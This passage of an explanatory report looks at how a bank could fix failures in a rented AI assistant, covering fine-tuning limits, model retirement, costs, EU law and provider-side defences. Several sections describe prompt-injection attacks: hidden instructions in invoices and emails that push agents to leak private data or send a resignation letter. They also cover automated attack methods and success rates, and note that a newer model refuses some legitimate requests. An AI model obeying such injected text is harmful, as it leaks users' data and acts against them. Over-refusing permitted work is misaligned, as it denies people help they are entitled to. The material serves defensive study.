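| The customer's own machines | Any open-weight model whose licence allows it | The customer runs everything |

A team that builds on Gemini 3.8 Flash can therefore fine-tune the model it already uses, but one that builds on Gemini 4, a current Claude or the newest GPT models would first have to switch models. That is a much bigger change than the fix it wanted to make.

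### How much control a training service gives

Buying training from a provider is also more limited than training an open-weight model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three main settings: the number of passes over the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier for the size of each training step. The customer supplies prompts and good answers, and Google's software runs the training.

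A fine-tuning service that accepts only examples and three settings is enough for Finding A, where the bank can write good answers to questions about savings. But it can't run the most successful repairs for prompt injection, because SecPO changes the training formula and SecOPD needs the probability that the original model gives to each token.

Google also sells reinforcement fine-tuning, which gives the customer more control because the customer writes the reward. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed two supported models in August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The reward can come from ordinary code, another language model or a custom program. For Finding C, the bank could write code that gives a low score to any reply containing an outside link. But this reward scores the reply as a whole, the weakness Peng and colleagues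 identified, so persistent attackers would probably still succeed often.

Training can also remove an ability the customer wanted to keep. Many current models reason step by step before they answer. In guidance from the Gemini 2.5 period, Google Cloud explained that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to go straight to the answer, and suggested turning this reasoning off or down for tuned tasks. This would do little harm to a standard reply about investing, but it could harm the answer to the question about Friday's payment, where the assistant has to combine an invoice, a balance and several other payments.

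In the same guidance, Google excluded supervised fine-tuning from its service-level agreements, which commit it to a minimum standard of service, such as the share of time a product is available. A bank with an urgent safety failure therefore couldn't have relied on such an agreement to guarantee that its training job would finish by a certain day.

### Training data that a provider may reject

To teach a model to decline abusive requests, the bank has to include such requests in the training data. For Finding B, supervised fine-tuning requires the tester's request for insulting dialogue, paired with a polite refusal. Preference tuning also requires the insults themselves, because it compares a good reply with a bad one. A provider that scans the training file for harmful text will therefore find many examples of it.

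Microsoft's documentation described two such checks in 2025. Before training, Microsoft scanned the data for categories such as violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If it found content above a set severity, the job failed and the customer received a message naming the categories. After training, Microsoft tested the finished model with conversations designed to draw out harmful replies, and blocked its deployment if too many replies were harmful.

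The second check is a sensible protection because training easily weakens a model's safeguards. The first check depends more on an example's text than on its purpose. Training a model on abuse followed by a refusal has a very different effect from training it on abuse followed by more abuse, but both files contain abuse. The scan can also miss damaging data, such as the examples that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo only to be obedient.

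The obstacle varies a good deal between the bank's three findings.

| Finding | What the training data contains | Likely result of a scan for harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| A, investment advice | Ordinary questions about savings, with good answers | Passes |
| B, abusive text | Requests for insults, and for preference tuning the insults themselves | May fail |
| C, hidden instructions | Invoices with an unrelated request inserted, such as a question about yoga | Passes |

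For Finding B, the bank could train only on mild examples, then test whether the model also declines the severe ones. This might work, because Zhang and colleagues' one-example repair used an example that contained nothing offensive. However, their repair restored a tendency to refuse that training had just weakened, while Finding B came from an untuned model that had never learned to refuse this trick. The bank might therefore need examples close to the tester's, which are the most likely to fail the scan.

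### When the base model retires

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a tuned model stops working when the provider retires its base. OpenAI was due to remove the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models on 23 October 2026. It recommended an untuned replacement for each, such as GPT-5.5 for a tuned GPT-4, so customers would lose their fine-tuning. Customers who had not trained a model before May could no longer start.

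Google's customers have had a similar problem with timing. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a company running tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in production wrote that the base model was due to shut down on 17 June 2026, while Google offered no fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. Google then postponed the shutdown, and by May Google Cloud listed the retirement date as no earlier than 16 October.

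The extra months helped customers with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, who could try the preview of its successor. They helped the customer with the tuned Pro model less, because Google has announced Gemini 3 training only for Flash and Flash-Lite models. On 16 October, a Flash customer asked on Google's developer forum (2026) what would happen to tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash models after the retirement on 20 October. Training for Gemini 3 became generally available on 19 October, so even Flash customers had one day to use the finished product before the retirement.

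In the forum thread *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, another customer, Cristobal, noticed that a tuned model had the same expiry date as its base and asked whether each retirement would mean paying for the training again. The person who replied confirmed only that the model still worked and advised watching for announcements.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 June 2025, and its retirement date is 20 October 2026, 16 months later. If Gemini 3.5 Flash lasts as long, a team that trained it on the first day of general availability, five months after release, could use the tuned model for about 11 months. It would have less time if it trained the model later to fix a newly discovered failure. Google also stops giving new customers access to training a month before a model retires.

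On Bedrock, a tuned model can become harder to keep even before its base model is retired. Once the base is in the Legacy state, AWS lets existing customers keep using the tuned model, but they can't buy new reserved capacity for it, and the model's maker may raise the price. Customers who don't use the model for 15 days may also lose access, so a team that keeps its tuned model as a backup could lose it.

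When the base model is retired, the bank keeps its training examples, which are the part of fine-tuning that takes the most thought. But it can't just train the new model on them. The new model may no longer give investment advice, so that training is unnecessary, or it may fail on different wordings that the old examples don't cover. The bank has to measure the new base model's behavior first and then repeat the full set of tests. Google Cloud's migration guide lists fine-tuning and regression testing as separate things to plan for.

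### What teams with working agents do

Most teams did not fine-tune their models even when it was easier. Pan and colleagues collected their evidence between April and November 2025, before OpenAI announced the closure of its fine-tuning service, and in 14 of their 20 case studies the team did not tune the model's weights.

Pan and colleagues combined case studies with an online survey. Fourteen of the agents in the case studies were in full production, and six were pilots with real users. Groups of two to five researchers interviewed the engineers behind each agent for 30 to 90 minutes. At least three researchers then coded each set of notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The survey covered 306 people who build agents, and the researchers kept the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial. Finance and banking was one of the most common fields, named for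 44% of the 69 agents whose field was known.

Teams avoided training mainly because prompts carry over to a new model better than fine-tuning does. They also found that prompting needed fewer examples. Of the 17 teams that used closed models, ten named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the strongest models available at the time. AWS removed Sonnet 4 from most regions in October 2026 and will remove Opus 4.1 in January 2027, and OpenAI will withdraw o3 on 11 December 2026. If those ten teams had been able to train these models, they would all have had to repeat the work within about 18 months of the interviews.

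A model upgrade can also break prompts. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that a newer model had broken their agents because their prompts and tests depended on the old model's behavior. One team therefore kept older models running alongside the new ones. Still, an engineer can adjust a prompt and rerun the tests in a day, while a new adapter needs a training run and a wider set of tests.

Of the three teams with open-weight models, one had so much traffic that renting would have cost too much, so it used graphics processors the company already owned to train a model for maintaining computer infrastructure. Others used open-weight models because of rules against sharing sensitive data with an outside provider.

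These figures don't measure the share of all companies that fine-tune. The researchers began with contacts at large technology firms and expanded from there, most case-study teams were in the Americas, and companies chose whether to take part. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, a count of 14 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 46% to 88%. Pan and colleagues present the study as qualitative evidence of how teams work.

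The study is also mainly about making agents perform well, and only 12% of the surveyed teams gave reducing risk as a reason for building an agent. A team that rejects training as a way to improve accuracy might still accept it for a dangerous failure that nothing else fixes, and the interviews don't show how often that happens. But many capable teams in the interviews, some of them at companies with their own AI researchers, thought training wasn't worth it.

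### The cost of one repair

Training itself is cheap. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, so suppose that the bank prepares 500 for Finding A, half of them requests for advice and half harmless questions about investing. If each example averages 1,000 tokens and training makes three passes, the job uses

500 × 1,000 × 3 = 1.5 million training tokens

Google charges by this number. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, one run costs $37.50, and five trial runs cost about $190.

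Staff time costs far more. The table assumes a rate of $100 an hour and ten minutes for a compliance specialist to write or check each example. It allows one week for an engineer to prepare and run the training, and three weeks for the wider tests.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking examples | 83 hours | $8,300 |
| Preparing and running the training | 40 hours | $4,000 |
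| Training tokens | Five runs | $190 |
| Testing by staff | 120 hours | $12,000 |
| Model use during tests | 10,000 requests | $160 |
| **Total for the first repair** | | **About $24,700** |

When the provider retires the base model, the bank can reuse most of the examples but has to pay about $16,300 to redo everything else. By comparison, revising and testing the system prompt would take one person three days and cost $2,400.

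Running the tuned model may cost more than all of this. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* sets the price of a tuned model at 1.5 times that of its base when the customer chooses the region. Through Google's global service, where requests may be processed in any region, a tuned model costs the same as its base. Suppose that the bank must keep its data in the European Union, and that each of its 200,000 daily conversations uses 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. From 1 January 2027, Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost $1.65 per million input tokens and $8.25 per million output tokens in a chosen region, so the bank would pay

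800 × $1.65 + 100 × $8.25 = $2,145 a day for the ordinary model

The tuned model would raise the cost by half, adding about $1,070 a day, or $391,000 a year, before any discounts for text that repeats between requests. A company with 2,000 conversations a day would pay only about $3,900 more a year, so for a small product the main expense is staff time.

The bank can avoid most of the extra charge by sending only questions about investing to the tuned model. More than half of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey already use several models. If a classifier sent 1% of conversations to the tuned model, the extra charge would fall to about $3,900 a year. Any investing question the classifier missed would go to the ordinary model, which would still have the revised prompt.

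The value of training then depends on how often the revised prompt still fails. Suppose that customers ask 10,000 such questions a month, that the revised prompt fails on 1% of them, and that training would reduce this to 0.2%. Training would prevent 80 unauthorised recommendations a month, or 960 a year. With the classifier, the first year would cost about $28,600, or $30 for each recommendation prevented. That is cheap if a customer could lose money and claim compensation. If the revised prompt already fails on only 0.1% of questions, even training that eliminated every failure would prevent just 120 a year, at about $240 each. A bank can afford either cost, but a start-up with two engineers probably can't spare one of them for a month.

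### Legal duties after changing a model

Some companies avoid fine-tuning because they fear it will make them legally responsible for the whole model. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. A British bank could come under the Act if it offers its assistant to customers in the EU.

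Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't bring these duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is instead fixed at about 3.3 × 10²² operations for most general-purpose models and 100 times that for the most powerful class.

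Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. If the bank trained a model with 27 billion parameters on its 1.5 million tokens, it would use

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the lower threshold. Even SecPO's run on Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight H200 processors, used at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.6% of that threshold. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document its modification, but not the original training.

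Other duties depend on what the finished system is for. The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. If the bank turned its assistant into a tool for scoring loan applicants, it could take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system, whether it made the change by training or by rewriting the prompt. An assistant that explains charges isn't high-risk, but the bank still has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, whether or not it fine-tunes the model.

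Legal risk is therefore a weak reason to avoid fine-tuning in the EU. Data protection would take the bank's lawyers more work, because examples taken from real conversations may contain customers' names, balances and debts. The team can avoid much of that work by writing the examples from scratch.

### Running an open-weight model instead

A large bank could avoid most of these obstacles by running an open-weight model on its own machines. No provider could scan the bank's training data or retire the model, and the bank could use methods such as SecPO. For example, AWS customers can no longer start training Llama 3.3 on Bedrock, but a company that has downloaded the model can keep training it for as long as the licence allows.

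The bank could also afford the servers. At the $5 per processor-hour assumed earlier, a server with eight H200 processors costs about $350,000 a year, and the bank would want at least two in case one failed. Two would cost about $700,000 a year, compared with about $783,000 to rent the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash at the bank's volume. The bank would have to test whether two servers could handle its busiest hours. It would also need engineers on call day and night, and their pay could easily cancel the saving.

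A bank also has heavy traffic and sensitive data, the two reasons some teams in Pan and colleagues' study chose open-weight models. The objection is a good one for such a company, because it can't fine-tune only as a result of the model it chose.

But moving to an open-weight model is a poor way to repair one failure. The new model would have its own weaknesses, and the bank would have to rewrite its prompts, reset its guardrails and rerun every test before it could start on Finding A. The bank would also lose the provider's built-in filters and future safety improvements. Attackers could download the same base model and practise on it without leaving a trace in the bank's logs, although they wouldn't have the bank's adapter. The open-weight model might also be worse at reading invoices or planning a series of lookups, so customers could get poorer answers to questions the old assistant handled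 well.

A bank that already runs its own model for cost or privacy reasons can reasonably use fine-tuning as one way to fix failures. A bank that rents its model can start smaller, by training a small open-weight model for a single task, such as detecting investment advice or extracting the total from an invoice. The assistant can stay on the rented model, and if the small model performs badly, the bank can replace it without changing the rest of the system.

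## Fixes that come from the model provider

A bank that can't train its rented model can still report the failure and wait for an update, move to a newer version, or switch to another provider. Reporting the failure takes little effort, but the provider decides whether and when to fix it. The bank can decide for itself to change versions or providers, but it then has to retest the whole assistant.

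### What a report can achieve

The bank can send the provider its saved record of the failure to rerun, with made-up customer details and the measured failure rate. The provider's response depends on whether it considers the behaviour a fault.

Finding A breaks the bank's rule, not the provider's, and other customers may want a model that suggests funds. The bank should therefore report it as a failure to follow an explicit instruction in the system prompt. Finding B may not qualify as a fault either, because insults in a play can be legitimate fiction. OpenAI's and Google's bounty programs also exclude jailbreaks. The provider is most likely to accept Finding C, because both companies reward reports of leaked data, but it could fairly reply that the bank's own app turned the address into a link.

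A bounty doesn't commit the provider to retraining the model by a certain date. Microsoft took between four and 16 weeks to close the ReLeak routes in Copilot. A bounty can also open after the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests run before release, says the company was still setting up the model's prompt injection bounty when it published the card on 24 July.

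A provider may make its quickest fix in its own product. When tests of Claude Mythos 5 found weaknesses in areas including child safety, Anthropic dealt with most of them by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, and planned to address them in training for later models. A bank that calls the model through the API doesn't get that system prompt, but Anthropic publishes it, so the bank can read the new wording and test it in its own prompt.

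### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini on attacks

Providers can also train against a whole class of failures before any customer reports one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5.

In the tests, a user asks the assistant to summarise an email or calendar invitation written by an attacker. Text hidden in it is meant to make the model call a function that sends out private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number, so the same text has to work for many users. Three automated methods search for effective text. TAP and Actor Critic produce ordinary sentences, while Beam Search looks for strings of random tokens. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences, at least one method succeeded on over 70% of test cases in every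 setting, and a highly successful attack cost under $10 to create.

The researchers then turned the attacks into training data in three steps.

1. They generated varied conversations with different tools, histories and private details.
2. They inserted thousands of attacks that had worked.
3. They added a warning to the prompt to get safe replies from the model, and kept only those that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

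The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples with supervised fine-tuning, and also used reinforcement learning on attacks. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results show whether the training generalized to an unfamiliar tool. The researchers ran new attacks against the resulting model.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
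|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, with no noticeable loss of general ability. But a real attacker would use whichever method worked best, and TAP still succeeded almost every time on the calendar. In an earlier test with 1,799 stored prompts built to beat Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness had they stopped at that test.

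In the same calendar test, Shi and colleagues tried a defense that product teams can use themselves. They placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. In this test, the warning helped far more than the training did, and the two together worked best. The researchers caution that the warning probably suits their simple setting, where the attacker needs only one extra function call, and that it could obstruct users who want to share private details. The bank should try the warning, since its assistant has no reason to send account numbers to outsiders.

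### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI runs a similar cycle, but also trains the attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that tests the agent in OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's full reasoning and revises the draft. Access to that reasoning gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who can't see it. In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also feeds attacks observed in real use into the cycle.

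OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) extends the method to the company's main models. GPT‑Red trains alongside a group of defending models. It earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing the user's task, so a defender that refuses everything earns no reward. In a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT‑Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of what the company calls GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

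OpenAI ran those tests itself and used GPT‑Red both to train the model and to grade it. A test by the security company Gray Swan showed almost no improvement, with an attacker given 15 tries succeeding 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published that comparison, and the attacks came from a contest among human testers, so the two results measure different things. But the bank's attackers will also differ from GPT‑Red, so OpenAI's results may not apply to them.

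### How robustness changed between versions in 2026

The two Anthropic system cards give the most detailed comparison of successive models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, after the Opus 5 card. All figures below are attack success rates with step-by-step reasoning turned on and without Anthropic's added protections against prompt injection.

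| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's stored attacks, 15 tries (July) | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's enlarged set, 15 tries (September) | Fable 5: 6.5% | Fable 5.1: 1.0% |
| Adaptive attacker on coding tasks, per try (July) | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Stronger adaptive attacker on coding tasks, per try (September) | Fable 5: 86.87% | Fable 5.1: 56.87% |
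| Attacks on a browser agent, per try (July) | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |

Each newer model did better than the older one it was compared with, but the scores depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's stored attacks in July and 4.8% on the enlarged set in September. Against the stronger coding attacker, it failed on 90.93% of tries and at least once in all 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained that attacker on the same 40 scenarios and allowed it 200 tries at each, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive test. This result is a better guide to what a determined attacker might eventually achieve than to what the bank would see in an ordinary week.

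The kind of task matters just as much. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding test in February, but when it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The bank's assistant calls functions and doesn't operate a screen. In the tool-use part of Gray Swan's September test, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 tries, which is encouraging for Finding C.

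A customer may also get a reply from a model it didn't choose. When Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks or biology block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8 this way. All the successful attacks came through those requests, and none came through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. An ordinary invoice shouldn't trigger the switch, but one containing an attack might, so the bank should log which model produced each reply.

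A model that resists prompt injections better isn't necessarily better in other ways. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes slightly more false factual claims. A bank that upgraded its model to fix Finding C could make Finding B worse or leave customers with fewer answers.

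### Why an upgrade can break a working assistant

The bank wrote its prompt by adding instructions until one particular model stopped failing. A new model may not need those instructions, or may apply them too broadly. A sentence that barely kept the old model from recommending funds could make a model that follows instructions more closely decline to explain what a fund is.

The guardrails have the same problem. Suppose the bank's output filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the old model's harmless replies but 0.4% of the new model's, because the new model writes longer explanations of saving and investing. At 200,000 conversations a day with one reply each, wrong blocks rise from 200 to 800 a day, even though nobody has changed the filter's threshold. Any automated judge also needs rechecking.

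Many teams would notice such changes late. In 75% of the case studies by Pan and colleagues, the team had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected results) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons on live traffic. Those methods work, but customers encounter the failures before the team finds them.

Switching provider adds more work. Besides adjusting the prompt and thresholds, the bank has to adapt the format of its tool calls, learn a different set of built-in filters and sign a new data protection agreement. The switch may be worthwhile if the gap between the models is large, as it was between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's July test. A gap on a public test justifies trying the other model on the bank's own cases, but not switching without that trial.

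### Pinning a version

Pinning means naming an exact version of the model in every request. Providers often offer a general name that points to whichever version they currently recommend, and a bank that uses it can get a new model overnight. Pinning prevents this, though the provider can still change the filters around the model. Pinning also keeps out improvements, including new training against attacks, until the bank switches to a newer version.

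A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it, and the minimum notice depends on the kind of model.

| Model | Minimum notice before shutdown |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Amazon Bedrock, most models launched there since 7 September 2026 | 6 months |
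| Amazon Bedrock, some models launched there since that date | 45 days |

OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or legal compliance, and says it will then give as much notice as it reasonably can. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date, but doesn't promise to.

OpenAI also recommends a replacement for each retired model, but the replacement may not last long. When it announced the end of `chatgpt-4o-latest`, it recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`. The old model shut down on 17 February 2026 and the recommended one on 23 July, so a team that switched on the last possible day had to switch again five months later. A bank should therefore use a generally available model, rather than a chat variant or preview, for an assistant it has spent weeks testing.

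The terms can also depend on where the bank rents the model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, retirement dates on Bedrock may differ from those the model's maker publishes, and only the dates on Bedrock's page for the model apply there. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception and follows OpenAI's terms. AWS doesn't move customers to a replacement, so their requests fail after the retirement date.

### A migration test on the three findings

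The bank can first run its regression set and withheld cases on the old and new models with the same prompt. It can then adjust the prompt for the new model and run them again, so that only one thing changes at a time. The figures below are made up.

| Test | Old model | New model, old prompt | New model, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommends an investment | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A: declines a harmless question about investing | 2% | 9% | 2% |
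| B: writes abuse within ten tries | 12% | 20% | 15% |
| C: follows the hidden instruction | 13% | 2% | 2% |
| C: leaks data with the link rules on | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers the question about Friday correctly | 94% | 96% | 96% |

With the old prompt, the new model seems to repair Finding C well but serve customers who ask about investing badly. The revised prompt removes most of that problem. Finding B is still slightly worse than before, so the bank must decide whether its output classifier compensates enough. If the classifier catches 70% of the abuse from both models, the share that gets through rises from 3.6% to 4.5%, which the bank might well accept in exchange for fewer injections. It should measure the catch rate again on the new model, whose insults may be worded differently.

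Finding C needs two rows because code that blocks outside links hides the model's behaviour. Both models would score zero with the link rules on, so testers who ran only that version would learn nothing about the upgrade.

The number of runs limits what the test can detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs roughly

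n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs on each model. A rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 9% needs about 160. A rise from 2% to 4%, which would still affect many customers, needs about 1,140.

After these tests, the bank can run both models in parallel. The old model answers the customer, while the new one receives a copy of the same request and its answer goes only to a log. The new model should get recorded results from the tool calls so that it can't repeat an action. Copying 5% of the bank's traffic for two weeks would cost about $1,500, based on the earlier estimate of $2,145 a day for the full volume. With a new provider, the data protection agreement has to come first, because the copies contain real customers' questions.

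The bank can then release the new model gradually, as it would a new prompt, and should finish well before the old version shuts down. If it switches in the final week and a fault appears the week after, it can't return to the old version. On Bedrock, the bank also needs to use the old model occasionally, or it may lose access to that fallback.

### Could better models replace the bank's own fixes?

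The case for waiting for providers to fix the problem is stronger than it was a year ago. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a test in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If providers improve this quickly, a bank might spend months restricting its application to solve a problem that the next release will remove.

However, that zero came from Opus 5 with safeguards called auto mode, which checks incoming content for injections and blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded on 3.70% of tries and in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The result therefore supports adding other layers of protection as much as it supports the model itself. Auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products, so a bank that builds on the API would need its own equivalent. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true failure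 rate could be about 2%, by the rule of three. For its September browser test, Anthropic also used attacks it had developed against an older model.

Model providers don't expect training to solve prompt injection completely. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Shi and colleagues call training necessary but not sufficient. Far fewer attacks succeeded in the 2026 tests, but the results with the stronger coding attacker show how quickly a reassuring figure can change when someone improves the attack. These tests predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may do better.

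Finding A doesn't depend on any of this, because even a more capable model will need to be told that this bank lacks permission to recommend investments. A better model is more likely to follow the rule and may need fewer words of instruction. After each move to a new model, the engineers can try deleting old patches from the prompt one at a time and rerunning the tests, which also slows the accumulation of rules. For Finding C, they should leave the link restrictions in place in case the next model is easier to fool.
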